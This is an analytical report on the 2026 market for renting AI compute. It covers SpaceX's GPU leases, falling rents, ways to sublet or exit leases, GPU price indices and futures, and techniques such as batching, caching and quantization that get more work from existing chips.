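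SpaceX told investors it expected to sign more contracts like this one, and its lease to Google followed within a month. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. Anthropic has since decided not to renew its lease on one cluster of about 50,000 H200s, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*, so another lab may get them.

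But these examples all involve the same compute provider, and only a few companies, such as SpaceX and Meta, can build capacity before they have a customer for it. A lab that needs hundreds of megawatts within two months depends on one of them having excess capacity that no other lab has already taken.

Altman's appeal for GPUs shows what happens when nobody has spare capacity. In the spring of 2025, the company that would later rent out Colossus 1 was taking GPUs away from its own training to keep up with its users. A year later, it had an entire data center to spare. Anthropic would have had little influence over whether that capacity became available, however much it was willing to pay.

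## Giving capacity back: short notice, subletting and resale

A lab that rents a cluster for a surge in usage keeps paying after the surge ends, unless it can return the GPUs or sublet them. In November 2026, Anthropic was reportedly planning to give up about 50,000 of the GPUs it rents from SpaceX, while some startups were trying to rent out machines they didn't need. Rents for Nvidia's newest chips were falling at the same time.

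### Five ways to stop paying

Labs and providers rarely publish their contracts in full. The table gives the usual position in commercial leases, and individual deals may differ.

| Route | What the provider must permit | What the holder saves or recovers | What delays the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Nothing more, as the contract already grants the right | All rent after the notice period | Any initial lock-in, then the notice period |
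| Non-renewal | Nothing, unless the contract renews automatically | Nothing from the current term | The rest of the term |
| Subletting | A new user on its machines | The subtenant's rent, while still owing its own | Finding a tenant, security checks, wiping and testing |
| Assignment | A new customer in place of the old one | Release from future rent, minus any payment to the new customer | Credit checks and lenders' consent |
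| Resale through a broker | The same as for subletting or assignment | The resale price minus a fee | The same steps, perhaps with a shorter search |

Suppose a lab has 18 months left on a contract at $10 per GPU-hour, and the market rate has dropped to $8. If it can terminate on 90 days' notice, it pays for three more months and saves 83% of the remaining rent. If it has to sublet, the result depends on the rent and the delay:

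**share recovered = (sublet rent ÷ contract rent) × (months sublet ÷ months left)**

A lab that takes three months to find a tenant at $8 recovers 67%. A broker who found one a month sooner and charged 5% would leave the lab slightly better off, at 68%.

An assignment would recover about as much as a sublet. The new customer won't pay $10 when the market rate is $8, so the lab has to make up the difference. In return, the lab no longer has to worry that a subtenant will stop paying.

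### Leaving on notice

Under the October terms of the SpaceX leases, Anthropic can't leave either of its main agreements before April 2027. At the full fee of $3.1 billion a month, the notice period alone would cost about $9.3 billion, but that is far less than Anthropic would owe if it were tied to the whole term.

An exit right is most useful to a tenant when rents are falling, because the tenant can threaten to leave and ask for a lower rent without moving anything. When rents are rising, a landlord with the same right can threaten to end the lease and ask for a higher rent.

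McKay (2026) suggests in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* that new restrictions on data centers could also weaken or void some of the labs' commitments. But restrictions would make finished data centers scarcer, so a lab might prefer to keep its capacity.

### Finding another tenant

The five-year contracts that frontier labs sign are probably the hardest to assign. The provider's lender relied on the lab's promise to pay, or on a hyperscaler's, and has good reason to refuse a less creditworthy replacement. A sublet is easier for the lender to accept because the original customer still owes the payments. But a provider with idle machines may object to a sublet because it doesn't want to compete with its own customer for business.

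A cluster is also harder to hand over than an office. McNulty (2026) argues in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that a cluster's value depends on how it is set up, how well it is running, and whether the people who know its quirks are still there. McNulty cites a failure rate of about 9% a year for data center GPUs, which works out to about 49 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000.

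McNulty writes mainly about lenders, who may have to take over a cluster after a default. For example, the lenders on a $5 billion loan to xAI in 2025 gained the right to seize Colossus and rent it out. A subtenant is usually in a better position than a lender because the provider's technicians stay. But if the lab ran all the software itself, the subtenant needs engineers who can do the same.

According to McKay, one broker told The Information that a well-known AI startup had begun reselling compute even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. A server broker expected AI companies to rent out their GPUs whenever they weren't training new models. The gap between training runs may last only a few weeks, and the company will want its GPUs back for the next run, so this capacity suits overnight batch work better than a service that has to stay online.

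### The 50,000 H200s

SemiAnalysis described Anthropic's plan in a report to institutional clients on November 24, so the public figures come from press accounts of it. The fullest account, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), reprints a Chinese news agency's article. SpaceX had begun offering the H200s to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the $6.53 market price given by Ornn, which compiles an index from completed rentals.

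The percentage is correct, but the two prices are for different things. Ornn's is for rentals agreed in November, while SpaceX was asking $5 per GPU-hour for a very large batch available months later. Large customers normally pay less per GPU. SpaceX also has good reason to find a tenant early, because at that price each month the cluster stands empty costs it about $183 million in rent, while the discount costs about $56 million a month.

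Parekh writes that Anthropic "handed back" the chips, but Anthropic was probably still using them in November, because SpaceX was offering them for 2027. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026), another Chinese report, says only that Anthropic "may" not renew. It also says Anthropic executives had told analysts earlier that month that the SpaceX arrangement wouldn't continue past mid-2027. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back. A few days later, he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity.

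These accounts are compatible if Anthropic wants to swap old chips for new ones. The H200s are a small part of what it rents. Renting them out at $5 per GPU-hour would bring in about 6% of the $3.1 billion Anthropic is due to pay each month. If Anthropic gave up everything in mid-2027, SpaceX would have far more to rent out. At Google's rate of $11.46 per GPU-hour, $3.1 billion a month pays for about 370,000 GPUs.

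### How far rents fell

The table compares the reported falls. The Ornn peaks are worked back from its November prices and the percentage falls.

| Rental | Earlier price per GPU-hour | Late November price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, small Blackwell clusters | $15–15.50 | $10–12 | 20–35% |
| B300, Ornn index | about $14.30 in mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |
| H200, Ornn index | about $7.77 on November 11 | $6.53 | 16% |
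| B200, Ornn index | about $9.95 on November 8 | $9.07 | 8.8% |

SpaceX's customers renting in small lots had been paying about a third more than Google does. The price cut brought their rate down to roughly what large customers pay.

Even after its fall, the B200 rental index was still 48% above its late-August level, SpaceX资讯 reports. A separate measure of B200 rents rose 4.7% in the last full week of November, so the decline may have paused for that chip.

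Rents on longer leases seem to have fallen further. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) relays a report by The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30 to 40% within weeks. One customer, Eugene Cheah, who runs the startup Featherless AI, said he had signed three- to five-year leases for B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average.

### Why rents fell

The startups' sublets are the most direct evidence that some companies rented too much, but nobody has published how many GPUs they are offering, and brokers earn money when capacity is traded. Businesses' spending on AI has also slowed. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) quotes an economist at Ramp, a company that manages business spending, saying that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

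Labs don't necessarily need fewer GPUs when spending slows. In the week to November 15, Ramp's customers used 27.2% more tokens than a month earlier and paid 11.2% less for each, according to SpaceX资讯. How much computing labs have to do depends on the number of tokens, though efficiency gains can reduce the computing needed for each one. But falling token prices reduce the rent labs can afford, so rents could fall even while GPUs stay busy.

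Replacement by newer chips explains the returned H200s better than it explains the wider fall in rents. Anthropic has said that it replaces expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and older chips are a natural choice to drop first. But if replacement were the main cause of the wider fall, rents for older chips should have fallen the most, and on Ornn's index the B300, the newest of the three chips, fell furthest.

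SemiAnalysis expects a recent US rule on remote access to send more chips to the United States, Parekh reports. The rule took effect on November 19 and requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they couldn't import.

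The chips affected by the rule would reach American labs at different speeds. Chips already running in places like Malaysia could serve other customers from where they are once the Chinese tenants leave, but chips still on order need a building with power in the United States, and such buildings are scarce. The rule could therefore leave sellers with unsold servers well before it gives labs more clusters to rent.

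Something other than the rule probably started the decline, since all three Ornn prices peaked before November 19, and the B300 peaked about a month before that date. However, sellers may have anticipated the rule.

Expected supply in 2027 plausibly explains why longer leases seem to have fallen further than the B200's on-demand price. In June, JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. According to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX plans for 10 gigawatts in 2027, compared with 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September 2026. A customer signing a five-year lease in November 2026 will spend most of it in a market with those extra chips, so it should refuse to pay a 2026 shortage price for all five years. A customer renting for a week has to pay the current price.

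Credit is part of the explanation too. 财联社 says higher borrowing costs and data center construction delays have cooled demand for Nvidia's chips. A neocloud that can't borrow, or has no finished building, can't take delivery of servers even if it has customers for them.

### Has a glut begun?

A glut means owners can't find enough customers for their GPUs at a price that covers their costs. Rents can then fall a long way, because an owner who has already bought the chips does better renting them out at any price above running costs than leaving them idle. Late November's prices were far above glut levels. SemiAnalysis uses $3 an hour as a conservative rent for a GB300 cluster, and SpaceX's reduced price was still more than three times that.

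Parekh quotes SemiAnalysis telling clients that it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", but SemiAnalysis doesn't think the market has peaked. In its financial model, it assumes that a GB300 rents for about $12 an hour, at the top of SpaceX's new range, and it expects new Blackwell projects to remain profitable.

Opinion elsewhere is divided. A head of trading at Goldman Sachs called oversupply the biggest medium-term risk, and the investor Michael Burry said that if the reports were true, the fall had only just begun. Dell's chief operating officer expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, and CoreWeave's chief executive says demand is still growing faster than the industry can build. Dell sells servers and CoreWeave sells computing capacity, so both have an interest in describing demand as strong.

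The dispute is partly about which cluster sizes people mean. Musk said prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising, sometimes significantly, for tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). In early December, the investor Gavin Baker said companies seeking at least 1,024 GPUs couldn't find enough even if they paid more than November's prices (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026).

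Musk rents out compute and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia, so their word alone doesn't settle the matter. They also give different cutoffs, although fast networking may explain some of the difference. A 2,000-GPU cluster without fast networking could be cheap while one with it was hard to find.

Musk also said that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising. The average could rise even if every individual price fell, as in this invented example.

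| | Older GPUs | Newer GPUs | Average rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100,000 at $5.00 | 100,000 at $12.00 | $8.50 |
| After | 100,000 at $4.50 | 200,000 at $11.50 | $9.17 |

The average rises 8% because newer, more expensive GPUs make up more of the total. SpaceX was installing new chips throughout 2026, so its average is weak evidence of whether large clusters have become scarcer.

Still, other evidence suggests that large clusters are scarce. SemiAnalysis describes compute that is both large-scale and available soon as "a remarkably scarce combination", with prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. A surplus of small lots can't easily meet demand for large clusters. Fifty startups with 1,000 spare GPUs each have as many chips as the H200 cluster, but those chips are spread across fifty sites and fifty contracts.

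Some small customers, startups that lease compute and resell it, also found it harder to get enough GPU capacity in November, and some began buying their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. On balance, prices in late 2026 seem to have retreated from shortage levels, with unsold servers in some places and a continuing shortage of large clusters. A glut is still possible in 2027, when many more chips arrive.

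### When every holder sells at once

How much money a lab recovers from spare capacity depends on why it has too much. If its customers have moved to a competitor, the competitor needs more GPUs and may take over the lease at close to the full price. If customers are spending less on AI overall, the competitor has spare GPUs too, so the lab recovers less.

The second case is a serious risk because the labs share so many customers. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of companies account for about 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies slowed down first. The table again uses invented figures for the lab with 18 months left at $10 an hour.

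| | Only this lab has spare GPUs | Most labs have spare GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Sublet rent | $8 | $5 |
| Months to find a tenant | 3 | 9 |
| Share of remaining rent recovered | 67% | 25% |

In a general downturn, the lab loses money both because rents are lower and because it takes longer to find a subtenant. It doesn't take many sellers to cause this. In the earlier example of a market with a million GPUs, about 5,100 come free in an ordinary month. If tenants tried to sublet 5% of all GPUs, they would add 50,000, about ten months' worth of the usual flow.

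Lenders can make a fall in rents worse. Lower rents reduce the amount a neocloud can borrow against its GPUs, so it has to rent out idle machines quickly to keep up its loan payments. By late November, CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to a record low, and the financing arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it didn't lend to specialist AI cloud startups, SpaceX资讯 reports. Neoclouds and startups that might have taken over a lab's lease would then have less money to pay for it.

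If prices fall, a subtenant on a short lease can leave or demand a lower rent, while the lab still owes the original rent for years. Only a termination right lets the lab give capacity back without finding someone else to take it, and a landlord that expects rents to fall will want to charge more for that right.

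## Price indices, exchanges and futures

Unlike oil, GPU clusters have no public price, so a lab that wants to rent or sublet one has to find out what it is worth. Several companies now publish price estimates, and exchanges want to sell contracts based on them.

### Why real prices are hard to see

*The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes an AI company's chief operating officer calling Amazon or CoreWeave to ask for a price on compute. Comparing offers this way is slow, especially if the company would accept several chip types or start dates. The buyer also doesn't know what the seller's other customers pay.

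List prices are a poor guide because large customers rarely pay them. BCG says providers negotiate discounts and reserved capacity privately, and nobody reports the results. The public knows what Google pays SpaceX, for example, only because SpaceX was about to sell shares.

A buyer therefore can't easily tell whether a quote of $8 an hour is a bargain or 20% too high. Even if the buyer learns that a rival pays $7, the rival may have prepaid, signed a longer contract or accepted a slower network.

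### How four indices collect prices

A price index combines many rentals into one figure, usually in dollars per GPU-hour. The main ones use different evidence.

| Index | Where its prices come from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Prices collected online from clouds and marketplaces, plus a survey of contract prices for the H100 | H100, A100 and B200, hourly |
| Ornn | Completed rentals | Several Nvidia chips |
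| Silicon Data | Rental data adjusted to a common standard | H100 and B200 for the planned futures, daily |
| Platts | Daily assessments by a commodity price agency | H100, H200, B200 and B300 |

For its index, SemiAnalysis takes at most one price an hour from each provider and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It rejects sudden jumps that look implausible, and if a provider's price is missing, it reuses the last one for a limited time. These rules stop one bad figure from distorting the index, but they could delay its response to a real shortage.

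Silicon Data's partner dxFeed says its indexes draw on transactions across hyperscalers and companies' own clusters, but the H100 index used in a bet described by Struct tracks neocloud prices. A buyer should check which version a contract uses.

Platts, a part of S&P Global that publishes benchmark oil prices, launched GPU prices on December 1, 2026, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). It publishes 16 prices a day: four chips, each priced on on-demand and interruptible terms, both per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output.

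### Why a B200 has several prices

In early December 2026, index prices for a B200 ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 per hour, with the highest 35% above the lowest. For 10,000 GPUs over a month, that difference comes to $16.8 million.

Two indices can differ this much without either being wrong. Suppose a hyperscaler posts a price of $10, a neocloud posts $8, and the neocloud's larger customers negotiate $6.50. An index that averages the two posted prices would be $9.00, while one that averages completed neocloud rentals, 80% of them at the negotiated price, would be $6.80.

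Prices also depend on the contract terms, and interruptible capacity should cost less than on-demand capacity. Location, networking and the date of each deal affect the price as well, and each index adjusts for these differences in its own way.

There was a similar gap in H100 prices in April. Octagon AI's *NVIDIA H100 SXM Compute Price Up or Down by Apr 10, 2026?* describes a bet on whether Ornn's price would be above $1.77, which suggests the price was near that level when the bet opened. BCG's figure for the same month was $2.64, about 49% higher.

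An index can also stay flat during a shortage. SemiAnalysis' combined H100 index was $2.82 in January 2026, $2.83 in February and $2.80 in March. Over the same period, on-demand H100s sold out and the midpoint of one-year contract prices rose by about a third.

### Marketplaces for idle clusters

A marketplace matches owners of idle GPUs with people who want to rent them. An owner might list 512 H200s that are free for three weeks, and a renter might take half of them for seven days. On a marketplace with resale, such as SF Compute, a renter who finishes on the fourth day can sell the remaining three days.

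Standard terms could shorten a lab's wait. In the earlier eight-week example, finding a seller and agreeing on terms took three weeks. If a marketplace reduced that to almost nothing, the lab would wait about five weeks, or perhaps three if the cluster was already empty. The lab would still have to check the site's security, copy its data and test the machines.

The savings are greatest for small renters and for inference, because idle capacity comes mostly in small lots.

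Amazon's spot service originally let customers bid for unused machines. Although the company had a huge stock of similar machines, BCG says Amazon later replaced the bidding with prices based on longer-term supply and demand.

### Auctions of dated blocks

An auction can sell GPU time in dated blocks, such as 1,000 GPUs for all of Monday. If a lab needs both Monday and Tuesday to finish a training job but has to bid on each day separately, it may win Monday, lose Tuesday and pay for a day it can't use.

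A combinatorial auction avoids this by letting customers bid on packages. The bids below are invented.

| Bidder | What it wants | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Monday and Tuesday, or nothing | $150,000 |
| Startup A | Monday only | $90,000 |
| Startup B | Tuesday only | $50,000 |

The lab wins because its $150,000 bid is more than the startups' combined $140,000. If Startup B raised its bid to $70,000, the startups would win and the lab would pay nothing.

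Bidders can also offer alternatives. A lab might prefer B200s but accept a larger number of H100s for more hours at a slightly lower total price. Salmon reports that AI agents would turn a plain-English description of a customer's needs into a set of such bids.

Paul Milgrom's company, Auctionomics, is working with the exchange builder OneChronos on an auction for compute. Milgrom, a Stanford economist, won the Nobel Prize for his work on auctions and helped design the ones governments use to sell radio spectrum. In September 2025 the companies hinted that the compute auction would open soon. It isn't clear how much GPU time, if any, has since been sold through it.

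### What trades in late 2026

A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. When a cash-settled future ends, one side pays the other the difference between the fixed price and the index, and nobody delivers any GPUs. A swap does much the same through a private agreement, often over several months.

As of early December 2026, two big American exchange groups had announced GPU futures, but neither had started trading them. The contracts that had traded were small trades on prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

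| Venue | Product | Status | Published volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Bets on the rental prices of five chips | Trading by mid-2026, with a government order in September against its price tracker | $4.4 million through July 27 |
| Polymarket | Similar bets on three chips | Trading by mid-2026 | $285,000 through July 27 |
| CME | H100 and B200 futures | Waiting for approval | None |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | GPU futures | Announced without a launch date by September | None |

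The volumes come from Fortune (2026), which reports that more than $70 billion of oil futures trade every day. At that rate, about six seconds of oil futures trading equals the total value of GPU contracts traded on the two prediction markets by late July. The prediction markets' volume may have grown since then.

Each contract in Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA B200 compute in Q2* pays $1 if Ornn's B200 price finishes above a certain level. The contract for $5.87 cost 63 cents and the one for $6.07 cost 44 cents, so traders saw roughly a 19% chance that the price would finish between those levels.

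CME planned to launch its futures on October 5 (CME Group, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026). But 金融界 reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, extended its review to November 9 (*AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026) and then decided to add at least 60 more days (*华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*, 2026). Trading is therefore unlikely to begin before January 2027.

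CME's Terry Duffy questioned the long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). A few weeks later, the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to scrap its compute price tracker over national security concerns (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026, *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*).

It is unclear how far that order restricted Kalshi's contracts. In October the company was still arguing for separate H100, H200 and B200 contracts, so it evidently remained interested in the market.

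### A hedge on 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a lab expects to rent 10,000 B200s for one month next year at the market price at that time. It worries that the price will rise, so it fixes $6 an hour with futures or a swap. Each planned contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, so the lab would need 10,000 contracts.

If the index settles at $8, the lab receives:

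**($8 − $6) × 10,000 GPUs × 730 hours = $14.6 million**

The lab pays its provider $58.4 million at the market rate of $8 an hour. The futures payout reduces its net cost to $43.8 million, or $6 an hour, as planned. If the index had fallen to $5, the lab would have owed $7.3 million on the futures, but its rent would have been below the planned cost by the same amount.

The hedge works only if the lab's own rent moves with the index. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that the hedge may not offset changes in the lab's rent when the two differ. The last row below shows how large the gap can be.

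| | Index | Lab's rent | Futures payment | Net cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | $8 | $8 | Lab receives $14.6 million | $6 |
| Both fall | $5 | $5 | Lab pays $7.3 million | $6 |
| Index falls, large clusters rise | $5 | $9 | Lab pays $7.3 million | $10 |

A situation like the one in the last row may have occurred in late 2026. Ornn's prices fell in November, while Elon Musk and Gavin Baker said that large clusters were still scarce or getting more expensive. A frontier lab that had hedged with futures on an index of mostly small rentals could have lost money on them and also paid more for its cluster.

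The choice of index matters because the highest and lowest B200 figures in early December differed by $2.30, which is more than the $2 rise in this example.

The market's small size is a more immediate obstacle. Kalshi had about 517,000 contracts open in late July. If each paid $1, the total would be about $517,000, less than 4% of what this one lab would need.

A lab with too many GPUs could instead sell futures at $6 per GPU-hour before trying to sublet its cluster. If rents dropped to $4, it would gain $2 per GPU-hour on the futures. That would protect it against lower rents, but not against failing to find a tenant. CME plans to list contracts only 36 months ahead, so they wouldn't cover the last two years of a new five-year lease.

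### A payout doesn't deliver any chips

If the market is sold out when the hedge ends, the lab will have $14.6 million but no extra GPUs. A cash-settled future can't shorten the time it takes to obtain them.

The payout from a hedge could help a lab outbid another buyer for GPUs. But if every lab had the same hedge, they would all have more to spend on the same GPUs, and prices would go higher.

A hedge tied to a GPU price index may pay nothing in a shortage. SemiAnalysis' H100 index fell by two cents per GPU-hour between January and March 2026, so a lab that had locked in the January price for 10,000 GPUs would have owed about $146,000 for March. CME's futures would use a different index, but that index also follows on-demand prices, which can stay flat when GPUs sell out.

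A contract that delivers GPU time would be more useful in a shortage. The CFTC has asked for comments on physically settled swaps, according to Willkie (2026), but BCG considers delivery impractical. A contract with physical delivery would also resemble an ordinary reservation, and somebody would need to keep the chips available.

BCG's alternative is a long-term lease whose price follows an index. A lab might reserve 10,000 GPUs at the index price plus 50 cents. If it also used futures to lock in an index price of $6, it would pay $6.50 in total whatever the market price. The chips would come from the lease, which the lab would have to sign in advance.

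### The case for a compute market

Silvia Console Battilana, who co-founded Auctionomics with Milgrom, says in Salmon's essay that liquid compute and futures "will expand investment, increase competition and rationalize AI demand." Part of the argument is that a company will commit to a cluster more readily if it knows it can resell the hours it doesn't need, and that buyers who resell give others another source of GPUs.

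Public prices would also make offers easier to compare, which should push sellers to compete. Salmon compares compute to oil, where exploration companies had trouble raising money until futures arrived in about 1983. Auctionomics and OneChronos would run the new market, so they have an interest in this argument.

Operators could also use a market to sell capacity that nobody offers today. They often promise customers 99.999% uptime, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. If they promised 99%, they could shut down for up to 88 hours a year when the electricity grid was short of power. Salmon suggests that utilities might then approve larger sites sooner, and that operators could make last-minute sales of any of those hours when they didn't have to shut down.

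Cheaper borrowing could matter more for total supply. BCG estimates that a reliable set of future GPU prices would save data center companies $116 billion in interest on $3.6 trillion of investment from 2026 through 2030. A lender that could insure against falling rents would have less need for the protection of a tenant's five-year lease.

That estimate is probably optimistic. CoreWeave could borrow at 5.9% largely because Meta had promised to pay the rent, and futures don't protect a lender if the tenant goes bankrupt. New data centers also take a year or more to build, so cheaper loans wouldn't help a lab that needs GPUs next month.

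### Doubts about standardization and size

When the CFTC asked for comments in August, it listed its main concerns as opaque prices, a concentrated market, and GPU capacity that is neither standardized nor interchangeable, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). The agency had received more than 100 responses by late October, Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

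The lack of standardization may be the easiest of these problems to tolerate. An article on Webull points out that GPU-hours don't have to be identical, as long as the benchmark tracks customers' prices closely enough. Oil benchmarks already work this way.

The difficult part for exchanges is choosing how many contracts to offer. Kalshi prefers separate contracts for each type of chip over a universal unit of compute (Bulusu, 2026, *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*). Separate contracts match a customer's costs better, but they divide a small number of traders into even smaller groups.

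Trading was already very thin in the spring. The April H100 bet on Ornn's price had a total volume of $160. Buyers were offering 5 cents and sellers wanted 89, so anyone who bought and immediately sold would have lost 84 cents per contract. Struct lists a busier bet, on Silicon Data's H100 index, with a volume of $120,000 from 173 traders, which is still tiny compared with a lab's monthly compute bill.

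A few large companies could also distort the index. Each one-cent move is worth $7.30 per planned CME contract, so a company holding 100,000 contracts would gain $730,000 by moving the index one cent in its favor. In a market with few visible deals, a handful of rentals at unusual prices might be enough to do this. The CFTC's concern about manipulation by dominant suppliers therefore seems reasonable.

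Large buyers cause a different problem, because someone has to sell them the futures they hedge with. If Anthropic fixed the price of 370,000 GPUs, roughly what its SpaceX payments would buy at Google's rate, every $1 rise in the index price per GPU-hour would cost the sellers $270 million a month. Neoclouds could cover some of that from higher rents, but only on GPUs they hadn't already leased at a fixed price for five years.

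## Getting more work from the chips a lab already has

A lab that can't rent more GPUs, or can't wait for them, can try to get more out of the ones it has. It doesn't need a seller, a contract or a credit check to do this, and some methods take effect within hours. A fleet's output depends on three quantities:

**output = GPUs × hours in use × useful work per GPU-hour**

A lab with 100,000 GPUs that do useful work 60% of the time gets 1.44 million useful GPU-hours a day. Raising that share to 75% would give it 1.8 million. To gain as much at 60%, the lab would need another 25,000 GPUs. Renting them at October's H100 price of $2.74 an hour would cost $600 million a year, and in a shortage they might take four or five months to arrive.

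Improvements multiply, so if engineers also get 20% more work out of each hour, total output rises by 50%, as if the lab had rented 50,000 more GPUs.

### How idle the GPUs are

A lab needs enough GPUs for its customers' busiest hour, so many of them are underused for the rest of the day. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that requests in a day of Microsoft's AI traffic peaked at 1.7 times the daily average. A fleet just large enough for that peak would be 59% busy on average.

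Other measurements are similar. *DeltaServe* (2026) reports an average load of roughly 60% of capacity for a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix. *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving* (2026) reports an average GPU utilization of 64%.

Gao and colleagues also report a far lower figure, 18.9%, from replaying a day of real requests on eight GPUs. This figure measures how busy each chip's computing units were, and many of those units sit idle waiting for data even while the GPU is processing a request. The test used a small model on powerful chips, so a frontier lab probably does better. Still, a GPU that is in use 60% of the time may be able to do much more work each hour.

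### Larger batches and stored prompts

A GPU that answers one user at a time spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. If it batches many requests, it can fetch the weights once for all of them. Dylan Patel illustrates the trade-off with made-up numbers in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. The same hardware might write 250 tokens a second for one user, or 10 a second for each of 100 users, which is 1,000 in total.

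Larger batches quadruple output, but each user's reply takes 25 times as long. Ten tokens a second is still about as fast as most people read, but it is very slow for a programming tool that writes thousands of tokens before it shows a result. Patel thinks the average person wants 50 to 100 tokens a second. All the labs already batch requests, so in a shortage they can only make the batches larger and accept slower replies.

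Labs can also avoid processing the same text twice. A chatbot usually reprocesses the whole conversation every time the user adds a line, and a programming tool repeatedly sends the same files. The lab can store the intermediate results from the first pass and reuse them. This is called prefix caching.

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a March 2025 description of its serving system, shows how much caching can save. On one day, customers sent 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of which were already stored. Based on the throughput figures, reading prompts occupied about 95 servers on average and writing replies about 131. If reusing stored tokens took no work, DeepSeek would have needed about 218 servers to read everything afresh, so caching saved roughly 120 servers, or nearly 1,000 GPUs. The true saving is somewhat smaller because loading stored results takes some work.

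### Shorter numbers and sparser models

A lab can also store and multiply a model's weights using fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 shrinks a trillion-weight model from two terabytes to one, so one copy needs at least two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each, instead of four. The arithmetic is also faster. DeepSeek's 8-bit software reaches 1,350 trillion operations a second on Nvidia's Hopper chips, over a third more than the chips' theoretical maximum at 16 bits.

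DeepSeek uses 8 bits for most of the multiplication but keeps 16 bits for the core of the attention calculation, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. It trained its models at the same precision. A lab that lowers a model's precision after training has to check that the answers haven't become worse.

A sparse model saves work by using only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have 256 "experts" in each layer and send each token to eight of them. But an expert is efficient only if it receives many tokens at once, so DeepSeek has to process 3,200 tokens together to give each expert an average of 100.

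It therefore spreads the experts over many servers, and the smallest group that generates replies has 18 servers, or 144 GPUs. A lab with a model like this can't run it as efficiently on the single servers and small lots that are easiest to rent at short notice.

The largest gains come from designing the model and its software for one kind of chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) credits this approach with making V3 cheap to train and run. Patel says that V3's experts have the right dimensions for Hopper chips and that the model runs badly on Google's TPUs. He adds that a model tuned for new chips often performs poorly on old ones. A lab that rents an old cluster in a hurry may therefore get less work from it than the cluster's official speed suggests.

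Other engineers can copy published methods fairly quickly. About two months after DeepSeek described its system, a team using 96 H100s had nearly matched its throughput, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). It takes about as long to rent a cluster that is already running.

### Putting idle GPUs to work

*Day 6* also shows how a lab can use its quiet hours. It covers the 24 hours from noon Beijing time on February 27, 2025.

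| DeepSeek's serving fleet | Servers | H800 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 278 | 2,224 |
| Average | 226.75 | 1,814 |
| Difference | 51.25 | 410 |

DeepSeek moved servers from serving customers to research and training at night. If it had kept its peak fleet ready for customers all day, an average of 410 GPUs, or 18% of that fleet, would have stood idle. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes, that GPU time was worth about $19,700 a day.

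DeepSeek's peak server use was only 1.23 times its average, a much lower ratio than Microsoft's. It may have run out of servers. The company says it uses all of them for customers at busy times, and it had resumed selling credit only two days earlier, so demand could have exceeded what 278 servers could handle. The count also includes every server with a model running on it, however few requests it received.

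A daily switch between the two kinds of work can't make use of gaps that last only seconds. Gao and colleagues found that loading a model and preparing it to run takes tens of seconds, while in one five-minute window traffic jumped within a second to more than four times its average. Using such short gaps requires having both kinds of work ready on the same GPU.

*Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs offline work, such as document processing, on GPUs between customer requests. The system pauses the offline work in less than a millisecond when a request arrives, and resumes it only after the GPU has had no requests for a while. On 8,054 GPUs at the Chinese company Tencent, it raised utilization by 34.6% and saved the equivalent of 2,170 GPUs. Customers waited less than 5% longer for a reply to begin. This is stronger evidence than in most papers because it comes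 from a large fleet with real customers.

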